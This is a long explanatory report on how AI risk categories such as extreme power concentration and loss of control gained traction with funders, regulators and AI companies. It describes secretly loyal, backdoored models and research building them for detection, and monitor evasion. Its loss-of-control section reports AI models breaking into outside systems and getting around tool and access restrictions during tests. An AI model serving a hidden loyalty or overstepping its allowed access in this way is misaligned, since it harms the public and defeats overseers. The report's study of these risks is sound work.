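The report and the profile describe several ways this could lead to a coup. A government might build military AI systems that obey the head of state instead of the law, and the head of state could then turn them on parliament. AI systems might also have **secret loyalties**, appearing to serve their users while covertly advancing the interests of one person or group. Unlike a human spy, the same model can be installed in many offices at once. If staff at an AI company trained a secret loyalty into a model that helped to build later models, the loyalty could pass from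 one generation to the next until ministries and armies were using disloyal systems.

Exclusive access to the strongest models is another danger. The first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead of its competitors, and its executives might keep the best systems for themselves. They would then have better help with strategy, hacking and weapons design than anyone trying to stop them.

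A power grab might require only a small force. Hadshar notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small groups succeed when everyone else is too confused or frightened to organise against them, and AI could add to the confusion. But the profile acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The African examples don't show that so few people could seize power in Washington.

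In Caplan's terms, AI officials would be party members who never lose their faith. A regime staffed by them could stay loyal to its founder without world government or isolation. The term "stable totalitarianism" described the result and how long it would last, so it overlaps with value lock-in. The 2025 report focused on the seizure of power, which people can try to prevent.

It also proposed defences that particular groups could act on. Companies and governments could write rules on legitimate use into their contracts and into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Engineers could enforce the rules with audits and better security. Several institutions could share access to advanced AI so that no single group had a monopoly.

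### One profile replaces another

80,000 Hours published *AI-enabled power grabs*, the first version of its new profile, in April 2025. In June the profile replaced stable totalitarianism on the organisation's list. 80,000 Hours said it wanted to focus on the scenarios it considered most likely to be severe and urgent, which involve using AI to concentrate power. It also worried about small groups gaining dangerous control in ways that wouldn't count as traditional totalitarianism. The old profile stayed online as further reading.

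80,000 Hours said it was unsure about the change. It thought an extra person might do more good working on power grabs than on the risk of AI systems taking over, because so few people worked on power grabs. But it also thought the problem might look less pressing after more study, or might add little danger if people solved the other problems on the list.

The name changed again that December, with Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025). Its audio edition dates the update to December, and 80,000 Hours' *Narrations* lists the recording under December 12. *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's announcement on the EA Forum, defined the risk as AI enabling a few humans "to amass huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else".

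This definition is broader than the previous one because it treats power grabs as one route among several. A company or country might instead grow so rich that existing institutions no longer mattered, or people might lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it. The profile calls this last problem "epistemic interference" and describes it as the least studied. The wider category overlaps a good deal with gradual disempowerment, but it covers only outcomes in which some humans end up in charge.

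The new name is also milder, perhaps deliberately. The profile advises people working on the problem to use less adversarial language. For example, it says "power grabs" sounds "spicier" than "power concentration".

By January 2026, 80,000 Hours ranked extreme power concentration second on its list of the most pressing world problems, behind AI systems that seek power for themselves and ahead of engineered pandemics. It was still second in mid-2026. Small Wars Journal reprinted the list as *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), which brought the ranking to a military readership.

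Although the profile rates extreme power concentration "highest priority", it counts only a few dozen people working on the problem, at a handful of organisations, and even fewer of them full-time. It advises most readers to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because clumsy efforts could backfire.

### Grants and experiments

Some of the funding came before the new label. Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes a grant programme of up to $4 million that was already open to applications in 2024 and later funded 13 projects. They included journalism on AI companies' lobbying, guidance on competition law, and Formation Research's plan to forecast lock-in. The institute defined the problem loosely enough to include corporate monopolies and uncontrolled superintelligence, so only part of the money went to what Hadshar means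 by extreme power concentration. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours said it knew of only one public grantmaking round on the problem, a $4 million one that was probably the institute's.

Two further calls followed the report.

| Call | Closing date | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | February 1, 2026 | Contracts, seed funding, introductions to funders, expert advice and visits to its Oxford offices; no amounts given |
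| Longview Philanthropy | July 2, 2026 | Typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, plus career funding for around three months |

Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* was aimed at people with expertise in fields such as national security, auditing and competition law, whether or not they had a project in mind. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* was more ambitious. Its largest typical grant would be $3 million over 18 months, equal to three quarters of the Future of Life Institute's whole programme. The call lists twelve priority areas, including secret loyalties, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI that refuses to break the law. It doesn't give a total budget or show how much money has been spent.

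Forethought's budget is a poor guide to spending on the problem because its staff also study digital rights, space governance and the character of AI models. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million and set out a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026, enough for about 13 staff.

#### Building disloyal models to learn how to catch them

The most distinctive research has been on secret loyalties. Alfie Lamerton, whose group Formation Research began with lock-in, writes in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* that he was looking for a concrete technical project when the coup report came out. After hearing Davidson on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he planned a six-week pilot to train a secretly loyal model and try to detect the loyalty. When he visited Forethought, its researchers said they were looking for someone to do this sort of work. A few months later, he and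 his collaborators had what he calls the first "model organisms" of secret loyalty, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that people can already train basic secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss them. It also mentions a widely used model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weaker evidence, because a model can consult someone's views without covertly working for them. The paper argues that public scrutiny may deal with loyalties a company admits to, but that hidden ones need technical defences. Secret loyalties may be easier to detect than other kinds of misbehaviour because they have to favour somebody in particular,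 which gives auditors something to look for.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies secretly loyal models by what triggers them and how freely they act. A simple one might leak a particular file when given a password, while the most sophisticated would continually assess its situation and choose how best to help whoever it is loyal to. A test that searches for suspicious passwords could catch the first but not the second. The agenda calls for researchers to build examples across this range, check whether existing defences work on them, and find out whether a loyalty can be removed after training.

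Other people have joined in through a research event that Apart Research organized with Formation Research, where participants tackled these questions using ready-made disloyal models. One participant's write-up, *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, evaluates whether existing audits can find such loyalties.

### Company principles, governments and the press

AI companies have adopted some of the language. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on January 21, sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. It treats an illegitimate seizure of power by people using AI, including Anthropic's own staff, as one of the worst possible outcomes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the constitution's instruction that Claude refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate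 ways", even when Anthropic makes the request. The constitution compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

The same article objects that the constitution doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. This is a serious gap, because a military coup is the central example in concerns about power grabs. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026), published in Lawfare in April, argued that constitutional language may obscure who holds power over AI behaviour.

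OpenAI's wording is more general. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejected a future in which the benefits or control of AI are "concentrated in the hands of a few". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a report by the German technology site heise online, interpreted a later statement of principles by Sam Altman as a turn from artificial general intelligence towards questions of power. A company can oppose concentrated power in this broad sense without doing anything about coups or secret loyalties.

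These adopters are not fully independent of Forethought. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, and a Longview programme officer both praise the coup report on Forethought's *Donate* page. Longview also recommends Forethought to its donors. Forethought advises staff at AI companies, and Hadshar wrote both the profile and part of the report. The idea has reached a major company and a major funder partly through people who already knew and admired its authors.

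There is less evidence that the category has gained traction in the press or governments. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) led with the rule that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity, which is closer to the older fear of AI turning on people. Forethought's researchers have contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries support. This gives them a route to officials, but it doesn't show that any government has adopted their label.

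### Whether the reframing caused the rise

80,000 Hours changed the problem's name, content and rank within a few months, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. The name alone probably mattered little, because the problem was already near the top of the list as "AI-enabled power grabs" and stayed there after the name changed to "extreme power concentration". Discussing AI wasn't enough either, since the old profile had done so without attracting anyone to work on the problem full-time.

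More capable models clearly helped draw attention to AI-enabled power grabs. 80,000 Hours explained its June changes by saying that new issues had come into view as AI advanced, and that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. But the same reasoning applied to gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds, which it made emerging priorities in the same update. Progress in AI therefore can't explain why power grabs overtook them.

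Political events are harder to rule out. Longview wants to fund people to watch for governments putting pressure on AI companies and to work out "red lines" that companies could set on what they supply to governments. Anyone alarmed by dealings between governments and AI companies had reason to support this work, whatever it was called. The Future of Life Institute's programme also shows that some people were worried about AI and concentrated power before Forethought's report. 80,000 Hours didn't mention any political events when it explained the new ranking, but its staff may have had some in mind.

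The best rival explanation is the new research group, Forethought. Forethought says 80,000 Hours told it that its research was one of the main influences on the ranking. The claim comes from a page asking for donations, but Hadshar's role in writing the profile makes it believable. This explanation overlaps with the reframing, because Forethought did much of the reframing. In Lamerton's account, he was already worried about lock-in and had a group devoted to it, but he changed his plans because there was a specific mechanism he could build and test, and people wanted him to do it. A new group with good connections probably caused much of the rise, and it had more to offer than Caplan did because it had broken the danger down into problems someone could work on.

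### Ordinary politics and instructions for usurpers

Courts, journalists and opposition parties have long worked against concentrated power, so a sceptic might see extreme power concentration as ordinary politics under a new name. Some of the funded work supports this view. One Future of Life Institute grant pays for tools to track AI companies' campaign contributions, which reporters would want to do even if AI stopped improving. 80,000 Hours also accepts that existing laws and institutions might be able to handle the risk, since voters, the media and most people with power stand to lose if a small group takes over.

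The reply is that ordinary politics relies on rulers needing other people, and automation could end that need. This is convincing for automated armies and secret loyalties, which election monitors aren't trained to find. It is less convincing for a company that only becomes very rich, because taxes and competition law are the obvious remedies and many people already work on them. 80,000 Hours made the category more exposed to this objection by widening it in December 2025.

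Other sceptics doubt that the danger is separate from AI takeover. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems with enormous power and would have few humans to keep them in check. If the systems had aims of their own, they could keep the power for themselves. The remedies overlap too, since an audit for hidden aims could expose both an AI pursuing its own ends and one secretly serving a usurper. But solving one problem doesn't solve the other, because a perfectly obedient AI would remove the risk of an AI takeover but would also help a usurper seize power.

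Preventing concentration of power also conflicts with other goals. A single AI developer without competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety and could more easily keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Caplan described the same trade-off when he warned that fear of catastrophe could lead to world government. Hadshar argues that regulation and international agreements could manage the safety and terrorism risks without a monopoly, and that a race to become the monopolist would itself be dangerous.

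A more practical worry, which the profile concedes, is that writing about power grabs could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble in which each side tries to seize power before the others do. Even a sensible safeguard can help the wrong person. For example, closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to stage a coup but could make it easier for officials to stage one.

People who run governments or AI companies can probably think of the basic idea of an AI-enabled power grab unaided, whereas many of the employees and auditors who could stop them may never have considered it. Explaining the danger in general terms therefore seems likely to help the defenders more. The same argument doesn't extend to detailed plans, and the profile recommends audits and transparency measures partly because a usurper would find them harder to exploit. Yet its reading list includes an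 article on how the head of an AI company could quietly take over the world, and Forethought planned more research on possible threats for 2026. Experiments on secret loyalties raise the same problem, because researchers have to create disloyal models before they can learn to detect them. The models handed out at the research event were small, but a company could try the same methods on a much larger one.

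## Loss of control in official reports, laws and company policies

Legislators and company lawyers respond to new risks more slowly than a career organisation, which can rank a new problem second in the world within months of hearing about it. Legislators and lawyers have also mostly chosen a different label, "loss of control", which now appears in European rules for AI models, a California statute, and the documents AI companies publish to comply with both.

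### Three definitions of one phrase

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This excludes a case where an AI escapes from its test environment but engineers shut it down the next day. The first edition, from January 2025, also described a passive form, in which people stop overseeing AI systems because they trust them or can't keep up with them. This form is close to gradual disempowerment, a risk that was named the same month.

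The European Union defines loss of control more broadly. Its AI Act obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way to show that they are doing so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the code must always assess: loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and dangers from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if the loss is temporary or affects only one model.

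California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers "catastrophic risks", meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) summarises the routes to such an incident as CBRN attacks, autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks, and loss of control, which in the statute means a model evading the control of its developer or user.

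OpenAI has to satisfy both sets of rules, so its *Frontier Governance Framework* combines their definitions of loss of control. The framework uses the European wording, the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It then adds the Californian wording, which covers evading a developer's or user's controls and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This combined definition may satisfy two regulators, but it gives researchers little direction because it covers both a model that ignores an instruction to stop and a model that kills someone.

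### What the documents list

Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, writes that drafters of the European list "seesawed" over what counts as a systemic risk, and that early drafts included infringements of fundamental rights. The final code keeps these rights, but in a looser list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The code's examples include major accidents, harm to democratic processes, concentration of power and non-human welfare. The code therefore treats concentration of power only as a risk that a company might decide to assess.

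New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that both state laws and the EU's act built on the companies' own safety frameworks. These frameworks include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

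| Document | Risk categories | Traces of existential risk, s-risk, lock-in, disempowerment or power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| EU *Code of Practice for GPAI* | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Concentration of power, as an example of a further risk |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Malicious use (including manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons); malfunctions (including loss of control); systemic risks (jobs and human autonomy) | Human autonomy overlaps with disempowerment |
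| California's SB 53 | CBRN; autonomous crime, including cyberattacks; loss of control | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | None |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | "Existential threats" in a footnote; the "global balance of power" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | None |
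| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | "Structural risks", as a route to severe harm |

S-risk and value lock-in appear in none of the rows. Existential risk is only slightly more prominent. Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" in its footnote as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI removed existential risk from its own definition in 2025, as described in the history of that term.

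The International AI Safety Report partly covers disempowerment. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report treats effects on the job market and threats to human autonomy as systemic risks. But its discussion of autonomy mostly concerns individuals who rely too heavily on AI when making decisions, which is closer to what Sharma and colleagues measured in Claude's chats than to a whole society losing its influence.

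Some of the ideas appear in company policies without their names. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies when a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Permanence is the defining feature of lock-in, but here it only qualifies another risk. Anthropic also recommends that developers with the most capable models restrict their own insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that none of them can get around the rules on how employees use AI. Forethought proposed much the same defence against coups. However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone.

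### Different words for regulators

Companies seldom use "loss of control" as a category name in their own policies. Anthropic calls the closest equivalent misalignment in its scaling policy, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers it under "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Google DeepMind also classes it as misalignment. It starts to track a model more closely when the model is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". OpenAI's framework tracks self-improvement.

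The phrase "loss of control" appears in company documents written for regulators. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California, which covers "AI sabotage and loss of control" along with cyber and CBRN threats. Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the two documents differ in substance as well as wording. The difference is intentional. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the scaling policy and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. OpenAI makes a similar division. When OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework on May 28, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and that the new document applied parts of it to specific legal obligations.

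In June, Anthropic (2026) used the term "loss of control" in a proposal for legislation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four categories as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI that automates its own research and development.

Legislators adopted the method of capability thresholds and safety frameworks from companies, which took the label "loss of control" from the legislators. A search for the phrase in company policies, used to measure the label's traction, would find Anthropic's compliance documents but miss its main policy.

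### Persuasion out, manipulation in

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of capability: cybersecurity, CBRN, model autonomy and persuasion. The April 15, 2025 version dropped persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI described the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would count a capability as relevant only if its danger was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because propaganda is old, its effects are slow and hard to measure, and voters can change their minds again. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, such as its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations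 of influence operations.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that OpenAI was wrong to remove persuasion from its Preparedness Framework when language models were becoming more persuasive. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate worry about the thresholds for the remaining categories, especially cyber capabilities, the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

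Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the version of its framework announced on September 22, and said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory. It also argues against very expensive security for such models, because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

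That threshold leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it. A review of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly argues that the whole document relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

The EU published its code, with harmful manipulation among the four compulsory risks, after OpenAI's decision and before Google DeepMind's. The code may have influenced Google DeepMind. It is almost certainly why OpenAI brought manipulation back as one of the four categories in its governance framework of May 2026, which it wrote partly to comply with the code. But while the framework has three tiers of capability with examples for each of cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, it has only a paragraph on manipulation, in which OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory.

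OpenAI argues in that paragraph that monitoring after release will do more against manipulation than testing before release. The argument is better than its critics admit. Whether an influence campaign works depends on the accounts that spread it and the people who read it, and a laboratory test can't show much about either. But monitoring finds a campaign only once it has begun, and only if the people behind it are using OpenAI's services.

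### What gets a category in

OpenAI's five criteria suggest that, in general, a risk category gets into these documents only if someone can measure a capability, a threshold marks where that capability becomes dangerous, and a responsible party has to act when a model crosses the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how precise this can get. One way to reach it is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI. Suppose that progress in an ordinary year is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, with a factor of three from more hardware and a factor of three from better algorithms. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives

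9 × 9 = 81,

so Anthropic would look for something like an 81-fold gain. It would also have to be plausible that automation was responsible for much of the doubling.

The labels missing from the table fit this rule poorly. Extinction is an outcome that many different capabilities might cause. Nobody has a test for how much a model adds to the chance of astronomical suffering. Lock-in refers to how long a state of affairs lasts, which no evaluation before release can measure. Gradual disempowerment has no responsible party, because it results from thousands of companies and governments each replacing people for ordinary reasons. California's law would exclude it anyway, since the law requires the harm to arise from a single incident.

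But there are exceptions in both directions. Manipulation entered the EU code, and returned to OpenAI's documents, before OpenAI could assess it. Nuclear weapons are on most of the lists, yet OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study that danger outside a classified setting and builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. Cyber capabilities are among the easiest to measure, but Anthropic's main policy has no separate threshold for them. The International AI Safety Report covers jobs without a threshold or a requirement that anyone act, which is the least troubling of these cases because the report assesses evidence and is not binding.

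Loss of control is an awkward case because OpenAI's three tiers combine how competent a model is with how well it can hide what it is doing.

- At the lowest tier, a model reliably completes multi-step tasks but isn't close to an expert, and it deceives people only in narrow tests that push it to.
- At the middle tier, its work is broadly as good as a human expert's, and it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
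- At the top tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it would class a model that is highly capable but easy to monitor. It calls its tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The tiers also measure a model's ability to escape control, but not its tendency to try. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they consider both, but it is harder to set a threshold for tendencies.

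Measurement therefore seems to be something companies work on after a category is adopted, rather than a condition for adopting it. The part of the rule that holds up best is the need for a responsible party. In the laws and company policies, the main categories all concern something that one model could do, or could help somebody do, and that its developer could be expected to prevent. If this is right, secret loyalties are the most likely part of the power-grab agenda to become an official category, because a hidden loyalty is in a particular model and auditors can look for it. The case for gradual disempowerment would be much harder to make to a regulator, however good the evidence became.

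### When AI agents broke into outside systems

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology complained in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that people in AI policy often treated loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction. The institute proposed a severity scale. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work and there are few ways to contain the harm. Such a scale can also include smaller failures, and there were examples of these within months.

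That summer, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. On July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

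Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added more cases in October. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

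Whether any of this was loss of control depends on the definition. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI could still stop its models and did pause many of them. It probably meets the EU's definition, because a developer can't reliably direct a model that gets out of its test environment.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control, within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. But the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators narrowed some types of incident to those that result in harm. In the final law, a loss of control has to cause death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody would fall outside that clause, as would the best-known events that people might call a loss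 of control. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring.

#### Whether the vocabulary changed

Officials had mostly adopted the term before the incidents, so the incidents can't explain why they did. The EU code and SB 53 date from 2025. OpenAI's governance framework followed in May 2026, and Anthropic's proposal for legislation in June. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of research topics, gave loss-of-control risk assessment its own section in July, the same month as Anthropic's first disclosure.

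Afterwards the two companies mostly described the events in terms other than "loss of control". OpenAI's response of August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), discusses monitoring, alignment and security but never uses the phrase. A month later the company set up a scheme for disclosing such behaviour, under the title *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the dangers of released models into misuse and misalignment. Anthropic called its September report on the break-ins an "alignment assessment" and the October cases "unintended model actions".

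There are innocent reasons to call these incidents "misalignment" or "unintended model actions" rather than "loss of control". "Misalignment" describes why a model misbehaved, which engineers need to find out, and by the strictest definition nobody had lost control. But the choice also suits the companies, because "loss of control" is a legal category that carries duties, unlike "unintended model actions".

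Company practice changed far more than policy wording. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitoring of all such training and of evaluations with tools for its more capable models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step, and automated investigators then examine anything suspicious, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also promised to revise its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, and the revision could add loss of control. Anthropic has been slower to revise its own policy. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July 8 version, which predates its first disclosure, as current.

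The heads of both companies have written more freely about control. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether "we lose control of a model" depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they write about preserving "humanity's control over its own future" and using competition to guard against concentrated power. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment and power grabs share these concerns, but OpenAI's frameworks set no threshold for either risk.

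## Why some labels spread and others did not

Which labels count as successes depends a good deal on where one looks. Of the seven labels, loss of control has gone furthest in law, but LessWrong has no tag for it. LessWrong users have put the s-risk tag on 94 posts, but the main laws and company frameworks don't mention s-risks.

### The seven cases side by side

LessWrong's tags allow a fairly uniform comparison because the site counts every topic the same way. The ages and LessWrong counts in the table are from August 2026. Some other figures are dated separately, and the table has many gaps.

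| Label and founding text | Age | Citations of founding text | Forum posts with the tag | Dedicated organisations | Known funding | Official use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (Bostrom, 2002) | 24 years | 351 (undated) | 619 | Several | $196m from Open Philanthropy for AI risks by December 2021, not all existential | UN Pact for the Future |
| Suffering risk (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) | 10 years; 15 for the longer phrase | Unknown | 94; about 145 on the EA Forum (April) | Two | £2.36m spent by the larger one in 2024 | None known |
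| Value lock-in (MacAskill, 2022) | 4 years | Unknown | No tag; 83 on the EA Forum (September) | One, very small | Unknown | None known |
| Structural risk (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) | 7 years | Unknown | No tag; 34 for "multipolar scenarios" | None known | Unknown | A mention in Google DeepMind's framework |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) | 1½ years | 49 (March 2026) | 4 for "disempowerment" | None known | Unknown | None by name |
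| Extreme power concentration (Caplan, 2008; Forethought, 2025) | 18 years; 1 since the reframing | Unknown | No tag; 7 for "secret loyalties" | Forethought, in part | Up to $4m from the Future of Life Institute; later totals unknown | An optional risk in the EU code |
| Loss of control (no single founding text) | Unknown | None to count | No tag; 771 for "AI control", a research method | Many, mostly under the name of alignment | Unknown | EU code; California and New York laws |

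The citation counts are the least reliable evidence here. The *Nick Bostrom* page on Academic Influence, an academic ranking site, lists 351 citations for the 2002 paper and 323 for the 2013 one, a total of 674. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 for Bostrom's two main papers on the subject. The figure of 49 for gradual disempowerment comes from the Longterm Wiki's page on the paper, which doesn't name its database. Comparing 351 with 49 is not very informative when two counts of apparently the same papers differ this much.

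The forum counts are also flawed measures of interest. The count of four posts for gradual disempowerment is surely too low, probably because users are slow to create and apply new tags. The s-risk count overstates interest, because more than 20 of the roughly 145 posts on the EA Forum are announcements by organisations in the field about courses, vacancies, fundraisers, annual reviews and the like.

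### The 80,000 Hours list from 2016 to 2026

80,000 Hours has changed its published ranking of problems over time. Todd recalls in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that the organisation first focused on global health. By 2016 it rated "risks from artificial intelligence" highest. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the organisation's baseline assumptions made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area. Readers could take a quiz to see how other assumptions changed the result.

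AI has stayed at the top of 80,000 Hours' list, but the entry has been renamed. It was called "Power-Seeking AI Systems" when Small Wars Journal reprinted the list in January 2026, and the profile behind it mostly concerned AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. By July the entry was called "Loss of control", and it still was in November, although 80,000 Hours kept 29 items in its archive under "Power-seeking AI systems". European and Californian rules had adopted the term "loss of control" in 2025. 80,000 Hours may have followed the regulators, or it may have wanted a phrase that assumes less about what AI systems are trying to do.

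Extreme power concentration has ranked second under that name on 80,000 Hours' list of problems since at least January 2026. 80,000 Hours added gradual disempowerment and s-risks to its revised "emerging priorities" in June 2025, and both were still there in November 2026. Some other changes in the June update only tidied the list. For example, 80,000 Hours removed "building effective altruism" because it was an approach to solving problems rather than a problem, and made nuclear weapons part of great power conflict.

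The list records the judgement of staff at 80,000 Hours, which says they draw mainly on researchers and advisers who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, including Coefficient Giving and Forethought. A high rank for power concentration is therefore not independent of Forethought's opinion. The staff are "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in some ways. They add that factory farming and global health would rank higher without the staff's views on AI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain projects.

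A risk can rank high on 80,000 Hours' list without having gained traction, because 80,000 Hours favours neglected problems and says it would have to lower the rank of a problem that became popular enough. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens on many other risks. Loss of control and extreme power concentration are next to each other on the list, although loss of control has a research field and only a few dozen people work on extreme power concentration.

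### Competition for limited attention

Sociologists have long asked why some harmful conditions become recognised social problems while others, perhaps just as bad, don't. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. Each "arena" of public discussion, such as the media, has a limited carrying capacity, so problems and their promoters compete for space. Success in one arena can lead to success in another. Promoters also have to keep presenting their problem in dramatic terms, and the competition repeatedly produces new definitions of the same problem.

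*The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, a later article that summarises the model, adds that promoters need novelty because repeating the same message saturates an arena. In *Celebrity status*, Hudson quotes two other scholars on the resulting hierarchy. A few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins.

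Among AI risk categories, extinction receives the most attention. S-risk receives less, and two charities keep it under discussion. Critch's "robust agent-agnostic processes" receive little attention.

The model also explains why labels fare so differently in forums and official documents. LessWrong has hundreds of tags and can always add another. The EU code has only four compulsory risks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability. In short lists, a new entry often replaces an old one. OpenAI added AI self-improvement to its framework in the same revision that removed persuasion, and 80,000 Hours dropped stable totalitarianism when it added power grabs.

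Researchers have also redefined some risks repeatedly. For example, they described a slow loss of human influence as a "whimper", a "production web" and an "accumulative risk" before most of them settled on "gradual disempowerment".

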